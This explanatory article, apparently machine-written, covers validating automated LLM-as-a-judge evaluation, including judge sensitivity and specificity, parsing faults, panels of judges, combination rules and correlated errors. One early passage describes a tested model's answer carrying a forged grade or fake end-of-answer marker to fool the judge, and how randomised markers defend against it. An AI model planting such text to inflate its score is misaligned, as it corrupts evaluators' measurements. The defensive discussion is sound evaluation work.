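# Validating automated LLM evaluation with several graders, human spot-checks and unlabelled test sets

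## What does an automated evaluation pipeline measure, and how can it go wrong?

To evaluate a language model, evaluators give it a set of tasks, score its answers and report a summary figure, often the percentage correct. An ordinary program can score tasks with one short answer, such as multiple-choice questions, by comparing text. Essays, explanations and advice have too many acceptable forms for this method, and experts need a long time to read thousands of them. Since 2023, evaluators have given much of this work to language models, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). It is one form of automated evaluation, which *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines as scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items".

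A judge, or grader, is a language model that scores or labels another model's outputs. The pipeline consists of the judge, its prompt, the test items, the outputs, the code that reads the judge's verdict, and the final score. It directly measures how often a particular judge, given a particular prompt, rates the outputs as good, whereas evaluators usually want to know how often the outputs are actually good. Validating a pipeline means finding out how much these two rates differ.

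### From test item to score

*Model Grading*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), documents one example, the institute's evaluation software Inspect. Each test item has a question and a criterion, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "The answer should name Paris." The model under test writes an answer. Inspect then puts the question, answer, criterion and grading instructions into a template and sends it to the judge. Under the default instructions, the judge should reason first and finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. A pattern-matching rule finds the last such grade and converts it to 1 or 0. The reported accuracy is the average over all items.

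Small settings at every step can affect the grades. If the evaluators don't name a judge, Inspect uses the model under test to grade its own answers. The judge also reads the model's answers, which could contain a forged grade or a fake end-of-answer marker. To guard against this, the default template adds a random code to the markers around each field. The code changes with every request, so scoring the same saved answers again may not give exactly the same results.

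The average also depends on which items are included. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes a run of four items: one answer judged correct, one judged incorrect, one software error during scoring, and one judge reply with no readable grade. Inspect drops the last two and reports an accuracy of 50%. If a rule instead extracts the answer directly from the tested model's output and finds nothing in the required format, Inspect keeps the item in the average and counts it as incorrect.

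Some pipelines collect preferences instead of correct-or-incorrect verdicts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) distinguishes accuracy evaluation, in which the judge grades each output separately, from preference evaluation, in which the judge compares outputs from different models and picks the better one. The arithmetic of judge error is the same for both, with "preferred by people" replacing "truly correct" and win rate replacing accuracy.

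### How 60% becomes 66%

Suppose a system has answered 10,000 questions and 6,000 of its answers (60%) are truly correct. The usual standard for correctness is the human label, a person's verdict on the same answer. The judge's sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that it marks correct, and its specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the values that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses to illustrate a realistic judge whose two rates differ.

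| | Judge marks correct | Judge marks incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Truly incorrect | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| Total | 6,600 | 3,400 | 10,000 |

The pipeline reports 66%. As a formula, with θ for the true accuracy:

reported score = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66

The judge misgrades 1,800 answers (18%), but the score is only 6 points too high because the 600 correct answers it rejects offset half of the 1,200 wrong answers it accepts. A score close to the true value is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are sound. With 10,000 items, the ordinary 95% margin of error around 66% is about 0.9 points each way, which already excludes the true value of 60%. Increasing the test to a million items would only narrow the interval around 66%.

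Lee and colleagues show that a judge with these two rates overstates a system's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%. A system with 20% of its answers correct would score 42%, and one with 90% correct would score 84%.

The judge's errors shrink the differences between systems. A system with 70% of its answers correct scores 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%, compared with 66% for the system with 60% correct, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. The gap is multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.6. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge with a J of 0 approves correct and incorrect answers equally often, so its score carries no information about accuracy. Anyone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true accuracy from the raw score, but neither rate can be determined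 from that score alone.

Shrinkage alone leaves the better system ahead, but the order can change when the judge's error rates differ between systems. If this judge caught 90% of the better system's wrong answers instead of 70%, that system would score 0.63 + 0.03 = 66%, and its lead of 10 points would vanish. Fiedler measured a larger difference than that on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. On biology questions, the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, the true accuracies of the same two models differed by 0.3 points, while the raw verdicts showed a gap of 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

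Evaluators seldom account for any of this. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as correct or apply rules of thumb, such as varying the judge's prompt and combining the replies.

### Seven kinds of error

Sensitivity and specificity summarize all of a judge's mistakes in two numbers, but those mistakes have different causes, and a check that finds one kind can miss another completely. Some errors come from the rubric (the written criteria the judge applies), the human labels or the code instead of the judge.

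| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Random noise | The judge passes a borderline answer on one run and fails the identical answer on the next. |
| One judge's bias | The judge favours long answers, so a wordy system gains several points. |
| Shared error | Three judges all accept the same plausible but false proof. |
| A rubric that measures the wrong thing | The rubric gives credit for citations, and an answer with irrelevant citations earns full marks. |
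| Faulty human labels | A hurried reviewer passes a wrong answer, and the judge's correct rejection counts as a mistake. |
| Parsing faults | The judge's reply reaches a length limit before the grade, and the item drops out of the average. |
| Change after a judge is updated | A new version of the judge is more lenient, and the score rises although the answers are the same. |

Noise is the easiest of these to observe, since you only need to run the judge twice. The standard remedy is to set the judge's temperature to zero, which reduces the randomness of its word choice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), this reduced disagreement between repeated verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on one cloud platform. Two runs of the same judge disagreed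 on between 0.13% and about 10% of items, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

Much of this noise averages out over a large test. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed 4.9% of its verdicts between runs on the benchmark Arena-Hard, yet it put the same models in the top three and the top five every time. Averaging helped less with the two noisiest judges, both versions of Claude Sonnet. About half of their pairs of runs differed in which models they put in the top three or the top five.

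Averaging repeated readings does not remove bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested twelve judges on essay scoring, and nine of them reached a reliability of at least 0.80 from a single reading of each essay, on a scale where 1 is perfect repeatability. Their scores were still biased, in a direction that depended on the judge, so further readings only made a biased estimate more precise. A study of physics marking, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), found much the same with 60 essays and six runs of the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The judge's ranking of the essays was far closer to its own rankings on other runs than to the human ranking, and its correlation with the human ranking stayed between −0.07 and 0.26. These results suggest that repeatability is easy to demonstrate but is weak evidence of correctness. Even agreement between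 several judges can be misleading when they have the same bias.

A judge may also apply its rubric faithfully and still produce a misleading score. *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, examined 18 real programming tasks from two open-source projects. It found that agents of early 2025 often wrote working code that was hard to use as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. The automatic scoring used software tests rather than a judge model, but a rubric that covered only whether the code worked would miss the same problems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that once evaluators decide to automate, they tend to favour qualities that a machine can score easily over the ones they care about.

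Everything else in the pipeline is checked against human labels, so errors in those labels distort the results. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats human evaluation as the truth and assumes that people agree or have a procedure for settling disputes. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge will appear to be wrong 5% of the time. Some of these problems start with the task itself. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises writing tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and adds that vague rubrics lead to inconsistent grading by models.

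Parsing faults can outweigh all other errors. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable because the judge kept repeating itself and ran out of space before giving a grade. Once Ayyagari forced the judges to fill in a fixed form, at least 99.8% of verdicts were readable. The effect on the score depends on which items are lost. If 1,000 of the 3,400 rejections in the running example went missing, the reported score would rise from 66% to 6,600 out of 9,000, or 73%.

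The same fault can occur when code extracts answers from the output of the model under test. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, on one multiple-choice benchmark, a pattern-matching rule failed on 97.6% of answers from the smallest EuroLLM model but on almost none from the next size up. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), a poor parser would have ranked Llama 3.3 70B last among the models tested, although it was the strongest when the prompt contained no worked examples.

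An update to the judge can invalidate earlier validation, even if that validation was sound. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three judges scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, contrary to the common belief that newer judges are harsher. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and replacing version 3.1 with it changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%. Its written justifications were still specific to each proposal, so a reader who sampled them would have noticed nothing odd.

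Changing the judge's prompt can have a similar effect, even when the model stays the same. To imitate a silent change of scoring policy, *Who Drifted* (2026) regraded a fixed set of responses using the same judge with one added instruction to be strict and choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. Someone who saw only the new scores could easily conclude that the system under test had got worse.

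### Three sources of evidence

Evaluators can check a judge by having a panel of several models grade the same outputs, then combining and comparing the verdicts. Each judge needs one request per output, so a panel of three needs 30,000 requests to grade the 10,000 answers. Ayyagari's two pilot studies collected about 3,700 verdicts for roughly $33, including the cost of generating the answers. At that rate, the panel would cost under $300.

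People can label some of the outputs, called the spot-check sample, to see directly where the judge's grades differ from human ones. At five minutes an answer, skilled graders need about 17 hours to label 200 answers and more than 800 hours to label all 10,000. RAND, an American research institute, says the main constraint on evaluating language models at scale is that expert grading is slow and expensive.

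The third source is an unlabelled test set, whose items have verdicts from judges but no human label or answer key. Evaluators study the pattern of agreement and disagreement among the judges on these items. The expense is again in requests to the judges, but the method also depends on assumptions about how one judge's mistakes relate to another's.

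## What is gained by combining several judges, and how should their verdicts be combined?

Evaluators combine judges mainly to average out random noise and to dilute the bias of any single judge, such as a preference for its own answers. How much this helps depends on the mistakes the judges make and on the rule for combining their verdicts.

### Three small judges against one large one

In early 2024, the usual judge was GPT-4, then one of the largest models available. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a panel of three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) could replace it. On question-answering tasks, each judge compared an answer with a reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect, and the panel's verdict was the majority vote. The table shows how well the verdicts matched human labels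 as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member alone | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.873 (Haiku) |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Verga and colleagues' panel of small models agreed with people better than GPT-4 did on all three datasets, but its kappa was at most 0.014 higher than its best member's, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did slightly better. The panel helped mostly because nobody had to know in advance which small model would be best. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to "overthink", its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

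They also ranked models on Chatbot Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, and compared the results with a public ranking based on human votes. Here the panel averaged its members' scores, because three judges using a five-point scale often have no majority. The panel's rank correlation with the human ranking (Kendall's tau) was 0.778, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4. GPT-4 ranked another version of itself second, while people ranked that version fourth.

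The panel reduced this kind of favouritism. Verga and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy scores with human ones on questions that require several searches. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. The panel also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo. However, Verga and colleagues tested only one panel and left out mathematics and reasoning, which are harder for language models to grade.

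### The combination rules

Suppose five judges score one answer from 1 to 5, and the pass mark is 3. Judges A, B, C and D give 4, 4, 3 and 2. Judge E's reply contains no readable score, and the code records it as 0. In an earlier check against human labels, judge D's pass-or-fail verdicts were right 90% of the time, and each other judge's were right 60% of the time.

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
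|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13 ÷ 5 = 2.6 | Fail |
| Majority vote | 3 pass, 2 fail | Pass |
| Median | Middle value of 0, 2, 3, 4, 4 is 3 | Pass |
| Trimmed mean | Without the highest and lowest scores, 9 ÷ 3 = 3 | Pass |
| Veto by any two judges | 2 fail | Fail |
| Vote weighted by log-odds | 1.22 for pass, 2.60 for fail | Fail |

The mean uses the most information, since a 5 counts for more than a 3. It works best when the judges' errors scatter evenly around the true score. If the errors are also independent and similar in size, averaging three judges cuts the variance to a third. However, one extreme score can move the mean a long way.

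A majority vote discards how far each score is from the pass mark. It assumes that every judge deserves the same weight and is right more often than wrong. It helps most when the judges make mistakes on different items.

The median and the trimmed mean protect against extreme scores if most of the panel is roughly right. To use a trimmed mean, evaluators must decide beforehand how many scores to discard, which the median does not require. With an odd number of judges and a fixed pass mark, the median always gives the same pass-or-fail verdict as a majority vote.

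A minority veto fails an answer if a set number of judges reject it, however many approve it. This makes sense if the judges seldom reject good answers, because each rejection is then strong evidence that the answer is bad. The right number of rejections depends on the judges, and finding it requires human labels.

A weighted vote gives more influence to judges with a better record. If a judge is right with probability p, the best weight is the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), provided the judges' errors are independent, passes and fails are equally likely beforehand, and each judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. This gives judge D a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.41, so D outweighs the three judges who passed the answer combined. Using the accuracies as weights would reverse the verdict, with 1.8 for pass and 1.5 for fail. A judge that guesses at random gets a log-odds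 weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, which reverses its vote.

How the code handles judge E's unreadable reply matters as much as the choice of rule. If the code recorded the reply as missing instead of 0, the mean would rise to 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 and the answer would pass. The veto would not apply either, because only one judge would have rejected the answer.

### What a majority vote can and cannot repair

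In the running example, 6,000 of 10,000 answers are correct, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Suppose the evaluators add two more judges with the same rates, and all three err independently. A majority vote then passes a correct answer with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972 and rejects an incorrect one with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

| Rule | Correct answers passed | Incorrect answers passed | Misgraded answers | Reported score |
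|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5,400 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 66.0% |
| Majority of three | 5,832 | 864 | 1,032 | 67.0% |
| Veto by any one of three | 4,374 | 108 | 1,734 | 44.8% |

The majority vote removes 43% of the grading mistakes, yet the reported score moves further from the true 60%. The panel accepts most of the correct answers that a single judge would reject, but it still accepts 864 incorrect ones, so fewer wrong rejections are left to offset the wrong acceptances. A panel can therefore be worth using for its individual verdicts even when its average score needs correcting.

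The gain also depends on each judge being right more often than not on both valid and invalid answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that fail this condition. In the study, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14, item by item, as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and labelling five of those six sets took about 200 hours. By these labels, the share of valid feedback ranged from 86.5% to 95.4% across the six models.

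Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection rate for invalid feedback (53.5%) but the lowest approval rate for valid feedback (83.8%). Since only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge could approve nearly everything and still appear accurate.

A majority vote makes this fault worse. If three judges each independently reject 25% of incorrect answers, at least two of them reject the same incorrect answer only 16% of the time. Adding more such judges lowers the figure further, because majority voting pushes rates below one half towards 0, just as it pushes rates above one half towards 1. In the Python study, the majority of 14 judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of it, so no voting rule could have recovered those items.

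A veto does better here because a rejection is stronger evidence than an approval. If a judge approves 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback, valid feedback is only 1.28 times as likely as invalid feedback to be approved (0.96 ÷ 0.75), but invalid feedback is 6.25 times as likely as valid feedback to be rejected (0.25 ÷ 0.04). If 14 such judges make independent errors and 7.5% of the feedback is invalid, three rejections are enough to make an item more likely invalid than valid. Jain and colleagues tried different thresholds on their data and found that four rejections worked best.

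| Method | Error in the estimated share of valid feedback |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote, 9.7% of verdicts missing | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, 3.5% of verdicts missing | 4.8 points |
| Veto at 4 of 14, 3.5% of verdicts missing | 2.8 points |
| Regression with five labelled models | 1.2 points |

Most of the majority vote's error came from parsing faults. The rule required eight approvals, so a missing verdict counted as a rejection. After the researchers recovered most of the missing verdicts by matching misspelt labels and misquoted feedback, the largest error fell from 14.8 points to 4.8. The veto counts only actual rejections, so missing verdicts hardly affected it.

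The veto's figure of 2.8 points depends on the human labels and on the models tested. Jain and colleagues needed the labels to choose the threshold of four. Even with that threshold, the veto rejected only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, while approving 95.5% of the valid feedback. At these rates, the two kinds of mistake almost cancel for a model with 93% valid feedback, so the estimate is about right. For a model with only 50% valid feedback, the estimate would be 82%.

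The regression corrects for the judges' error rates instead of relying on this balance. It applies the formula from the 66% example to every pair of judge and tested model, with the share of valid feedback in place of the true accuracy. Fourteen judges and 14 tested models give 196 observed approval shares. The program looks for the 42 unknowns that best reproduce them: a share of valid feedback for each model, and a sensitivity and specificity for each judge. A penalty discourages estimates that depart from values already known from human labels, and it is heaviest for specificity. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because the program tended to settle on solutions that treated the judges' lenient approvals as correct. Labels for a single model made it as accurate as the veto. With labels for five models, the average error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

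That average comes from leaving out each of the six labelled models in turn, while the veto's 2.8 points is its largest error on any of the six. The comparison therefore somewhat favours the regression. The method also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every tested model. In Fiedler's biology results, one judge was far less reliable on one system's answers than on another's, so this assumption can be badly wrong.

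### When one judge breaks

Some judges fail completely on part of the test, for example by refusing to grade or by giving nearly everything the top score. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, worked out what this does to a panel's mean. If one of N judges fails on a share α of items, the expected error in the mean is:

error = (α ÷ N) × (average score when the judge fails − true score)

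Suppose one of three judges fails on 10% of items, and the code records a 0 where the true score is 4. The panel's mean score, averaged over all items, drops by 0.13. If the code instead reads the year 2026 in the judge's reply as the score, the mean rises by about 67. Adding judges dilutes the error, but the possible error has no upper limit at any panel size because a single wrong score can be arbitrarily large.

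This result requires scores outside the scale. If the code rejects anything outside 0 to 5, a single judge can shift the mean of three by at most 1.67 points, which is still enough to change many verdicts. Such failures do occur. Across the judges that Acharya and colleagues tested, an average of 0.6% of replies were unreadable on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, with a high of 33% for the smallest judge, Gemma 4B.

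Their remedy is the geometric median, which is useful when judges score several qualities. Each judge's scores form a point, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. For a single score, it is the ordinary median. It is more useful than a separate median for each quality when a judge's scores are plausible individually but odd in combination. Suppose the true scores for accuracy and clarity are both 2.5, and a faulty judge gives 0 and 5. Separate medians treat these as ordinary low and high scores. The geometric median gives the faulty judge less influence because that judge's point is far from the others.

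Acharya and colleagues tested three-judge panels on three benchmarks, replacing some of the scores with faulty ones. When 40% of scores were replaced with values far off the scale, the typical error on HelpSteer 2, a set of answers rated by people, was 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median. A simple range check would prevent most of that error. In a more realistic test, they replaced 30% of the judges' scores with random combinations of the lowest and highest values. Using the geometric median instead of the mean then reduced a small panel's error from about 1.45 to 1.18. When the faulty scores were zeros, the two methods differed little.

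With no faults added, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. The mean was also slightly better when the added errors were random and unbiased. The median therefore protects against faulty judges with little loss of accuracy, but only when they are a minority, so it fails if two judges in a panel of three fail together.

### Dropping or down-weighting weak judges

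In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) tested whether removing the least accurate judges improves a panel. The study used four benchmarks in which judges choose the better of two answers and the right choice is known. The panels had between 38 and 174 judges. Li measured the judges' accuracy on half of each benchmark and tested the panels on the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits.

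On JudgeBench, a majority vote of all 38 judges was right on 70.4% of pairs. Weighting the judges by their track record raised this to 73.9%, and keeping only the three most accurate judges raised it to 80.3%. In theory, a correctly weighted weak judge cannot make a panel worse. But the weights are calculated as if the judges' errors were independent, so related judges that repeat one another's mistakes get too much combined influence.

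Li found the opposite when the aim was a reliable probability instead of a verdict. Li calibrated each panel, adjusting its probabilities on labelled items so that choices given an 80% chance are right about 80% of the time. Li then measured log-loss, a penalty that grows as the panel gives the right choice a lower probability. The full panel had a lower loss than the top five judges on all four benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, where the losses were 0.006 and 0.013. Li argues that disagreement from weak judges marks difficult items, and that a reliably wrong judge becomes useful once its vote is reversed. Li recommends keeping weak judges if at least 30 labelled items are available, but removing those that often give unreadable replies or are reliably worse than chance.

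The loss figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. After calibration, the full panel's average loss on JudgeBench was 0.016. Every wrong choice has a loss of at least 0.69, so at most about 2% of choices can have been wrong, compared with 26% before calibration. Rescaling a panel's probabilities leaves the pairs in the same order and rarely removes so many errors. Until other researchers reproduce the result, the evidence better supports using a few strong judges when the aim is a verdict and labels are available to identify those judges.

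Without labels, evaluators can only estimate each judge's reliability from how its ratings relate to the other judges' ratings. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) examines how well this works on small samples. Its method alternates between estimating the quality of the items and estimating how lenient each judge is and how sharply its ratings rise with quality. Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten models and compared their combined scores with human ratings of summaries, dialogue and translations. The table gives the rank correlations for samples of 50 items.

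| Rule | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.715 | 0.441 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.536 | 0.718 | 0.439 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.702 | 0.420 |
| Mean without the judge that agrees least with the others | 0.538 | 0.719 | 0.452 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.728 | 0.450 |

Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates how often each judge gives each rating at each true quality level. On a five-point scale this means 20 numbers per judge, too many to estimate from 50 items, and the method did worse than a plain mean on all three datasets. AGORA improved on the mean by 0.01 to 0.03, but dropping the judge that agreed least with the rest gave much of the same benefit. Ahn warns that AGORA inherits any bias that all the judges share.

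Ranking models apply the same idea to pairwise comparisons. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into a ranking. Each tested system i has a quality score sᵢ, and each judge k has a discrimination γₖ:

probability that judge k prefers system i to system j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

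If two systems differ by one unit of quality, a judge with discrimination γ = 2 prefers the better one 88% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.5 only 62% of the time. A program finds the system qualities and the judges' γ values that best fit all the verdicts, so judges with a low γ have little influence on the ranking.

Xu and colleagues simulated judges of unequal discrimination and found that treating them all alike biased the quality scores. Adding comparisons narrowed the error margins but did not remove the bias, so the margins contained the true values less often. The extended model's margins contained them about 95% of the time, as intended, but the simulated judges followed that model exactly, which real judges may not. Xu and colleagues also stress that γ measures discrimination relative to the ranking the model has learned, not correctness. If most judges reward length, a judge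 that ignores it will look unreliable.

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar model with eight small open-weight judges on SummEval. Averaging the judges' preferences gave a rank correlation with human scores of 0.45. A Bradley–Terry ranking with equal weights raised it to 0.49, and estimating each judge's reliability raised it to about 0.505. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504. As in the study by Verga and colleagues, the panel roughly matched its best judge without anyone having to identify that judge.

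The judges' estimated reliabilities correlated at 0.72 with their agreement with people and at 0.90 with their internal consistency, meaning how rarely a judge preferred A to B and B to C, but C to A. The estimates therefore track consistency more closely than accuracy, so a consistently biased judge could still be rated reliable.

### A panel compared with expert clinicians

Some of the most favourable evidence for panels comes from medicine. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 to score 3,334 diagnoses for 300 South African hospital cases. Pairs of specialist doctors first agreed on a diagnosis for each case. They then scored 330 of the 3,334 diagnoses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and other doctors rescored 30 of these. The three models received the first doctors' diagnosis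 and reasoning as a reference, and the panel's score was the mean of the models' scores.

The table shows rank correlations with the first doctors' scores. The differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain the patient's first symptoms.

| Quality scored | Panel | Best single judge | Second group of doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
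| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The panel's rankings of the diagnoses agreed more closely with the first doctors' rankings than the second group's did. The correlations between the two groups of doctors are uncertain because they come from only 30 diagnoses, and the 95% interval around 0.40, for example, runs from 0.07 to 0.67. On those same 30 diagnoses, the panel had the higher correlation for all four qualities. Combining the judges added only 0.02 to 0.03 to the correlation of the best single judge, so most of the panel's agreement with the first doctors came from using strong judges with a good reference answer.

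The panel's scores were also about one point too low, with the gap ranging from 0.9 for diagnosis to 1.3 for differential diagnosis. A veto would have pushed them down further, since these judges were too strict, unlike the lenient judges in the Python study. Rouillard and colleagues removed the average gap with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from judge scores to human scores that never slopes downwards. Kendall's tau between the panel's and the doctors' rankings of eight sources of diagnoses rose from 0.78 to 0.82 after the correction.

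The most important safety mistake is passing a dangerous diagnosis as harmless. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the first doctors gave a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2 and another evaluator scored it at least three points higher. The panel's severe error rate was 4.2%, compared with 16.7% for the second group of doctors, though the doctors' rate represents at most five errors. All the evidence comes from one hospital study, and the doctors who rescored diagnoses did not see the full case records.

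Adding judges did not reduce severe errors. The panel's severe error rate was 4.2%, no better than the 3.2% for o3 alone. At least one judge made a severe error on eight diagnoses, and on five of those, two or more judges made the same error.

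## How many independent opinions does a panel contain?

Nine judges provide nine independent opinions only if, when one judge is wrong about an item, the others are no more likely to be wrong about it too. Language models share many of their mistakes, so a panel usually contains far fewer independent opinions than judges. Evaluators can estimate the number of independent opinions from a labelled sample.

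### The jury theorem

The argument for large panels dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied majority votes between a right and a wrong option. His jury theorem assumes that voters decide independently and that each is right with the same probability. Adding voters then raises the majority's accuracy towards 100% if that probability is above one half, and lowers it towards zero if the probability is below one half.

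When judges are independent and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges, 90% with nine, and 98% with 25. If all the judges made identical mistakes, the majority would be right 70% of the time at any panel size.

The table applies this to the running example, in which 6,000 of 10,000 answers are correct and each of three judges has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. In the middle column, the judges share one verdict on 39.1% of answers and vote independently on the rest. Among answers with the same true label, their errors then have a correlation of 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors.

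| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.391 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers misgraded by the majority | 1,032 | 1,332 | 1,800 |
| Incorrect answers passed by all three | 108 | 535 | 1,200 |
| Share of unanimous passes that are wrong | 2.4% | 10.1% | 18.2% |

The correlated panel still misgrades fewer answers than a single judge. Correlation reduces the reliability of unanimous verdicts most, because the three judges unanimously accept about five times as many incorrect answers as they would if their errors were independent.

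Philosophers have long doubted that real juries are independent. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that independence requires the truth to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the evidence that all the jurors saw, and adding jurors doesn't help if that evidence is misleading. Graders on a panel likewise read the same answer, often with the same prompt. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, partly because the jury theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are hard to satisfy together.

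### Effective votes

To count the independent opinions in a panel, record each judge's verdict on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that there are k judges, that these error records all have the same variance v, and that every pair has correlation r. The sum of the k records contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances of r × v each. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

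variance = (v ÷ k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A panel of n independent judges would have a variance of v ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of effective votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When the correlation differs between pairs, r is the average. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18 independent votes. Three such judges are equivalent to 1.68 and five to 1.95. Adding more judges with the same average correlation brings the figure closer to 1 ÷ r, or about 2.6, but never above it.

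The formula misses some errors. A judge's constant leniency does not affect correlation, which measures variation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that, for numerical scores, an error common to all the judges shifts the panel's average without causing any disagreement.

An average over pairs also cannot determine how often all the judges are wrong together. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half of the items. If they err independently, all three are wrong together on 12.5% of items. Suppose instead that there are four equally common kinds of item: one that all three judges get wrong, and three that only one judge gets wrong, with a different judge for each kind. Each judge is still wrong half the time and every pair has a correlation of zero, but all three are wrong together on 25% of items. The formula gives three effective votes in both cases.

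Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this point in general and measured the effect with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model based on the average correlation predicted 2.1%. Auditors should therefore count the items that every judge gets wrong, as well as calculating effective votes.

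### Nine judges against 100 people per item

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many effective votes nine models from seven developers provided. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main task was natural language inference. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, the judge chooses between two hypotheses. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, divided equally among those with low, medium and high disagreement between human labellers. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

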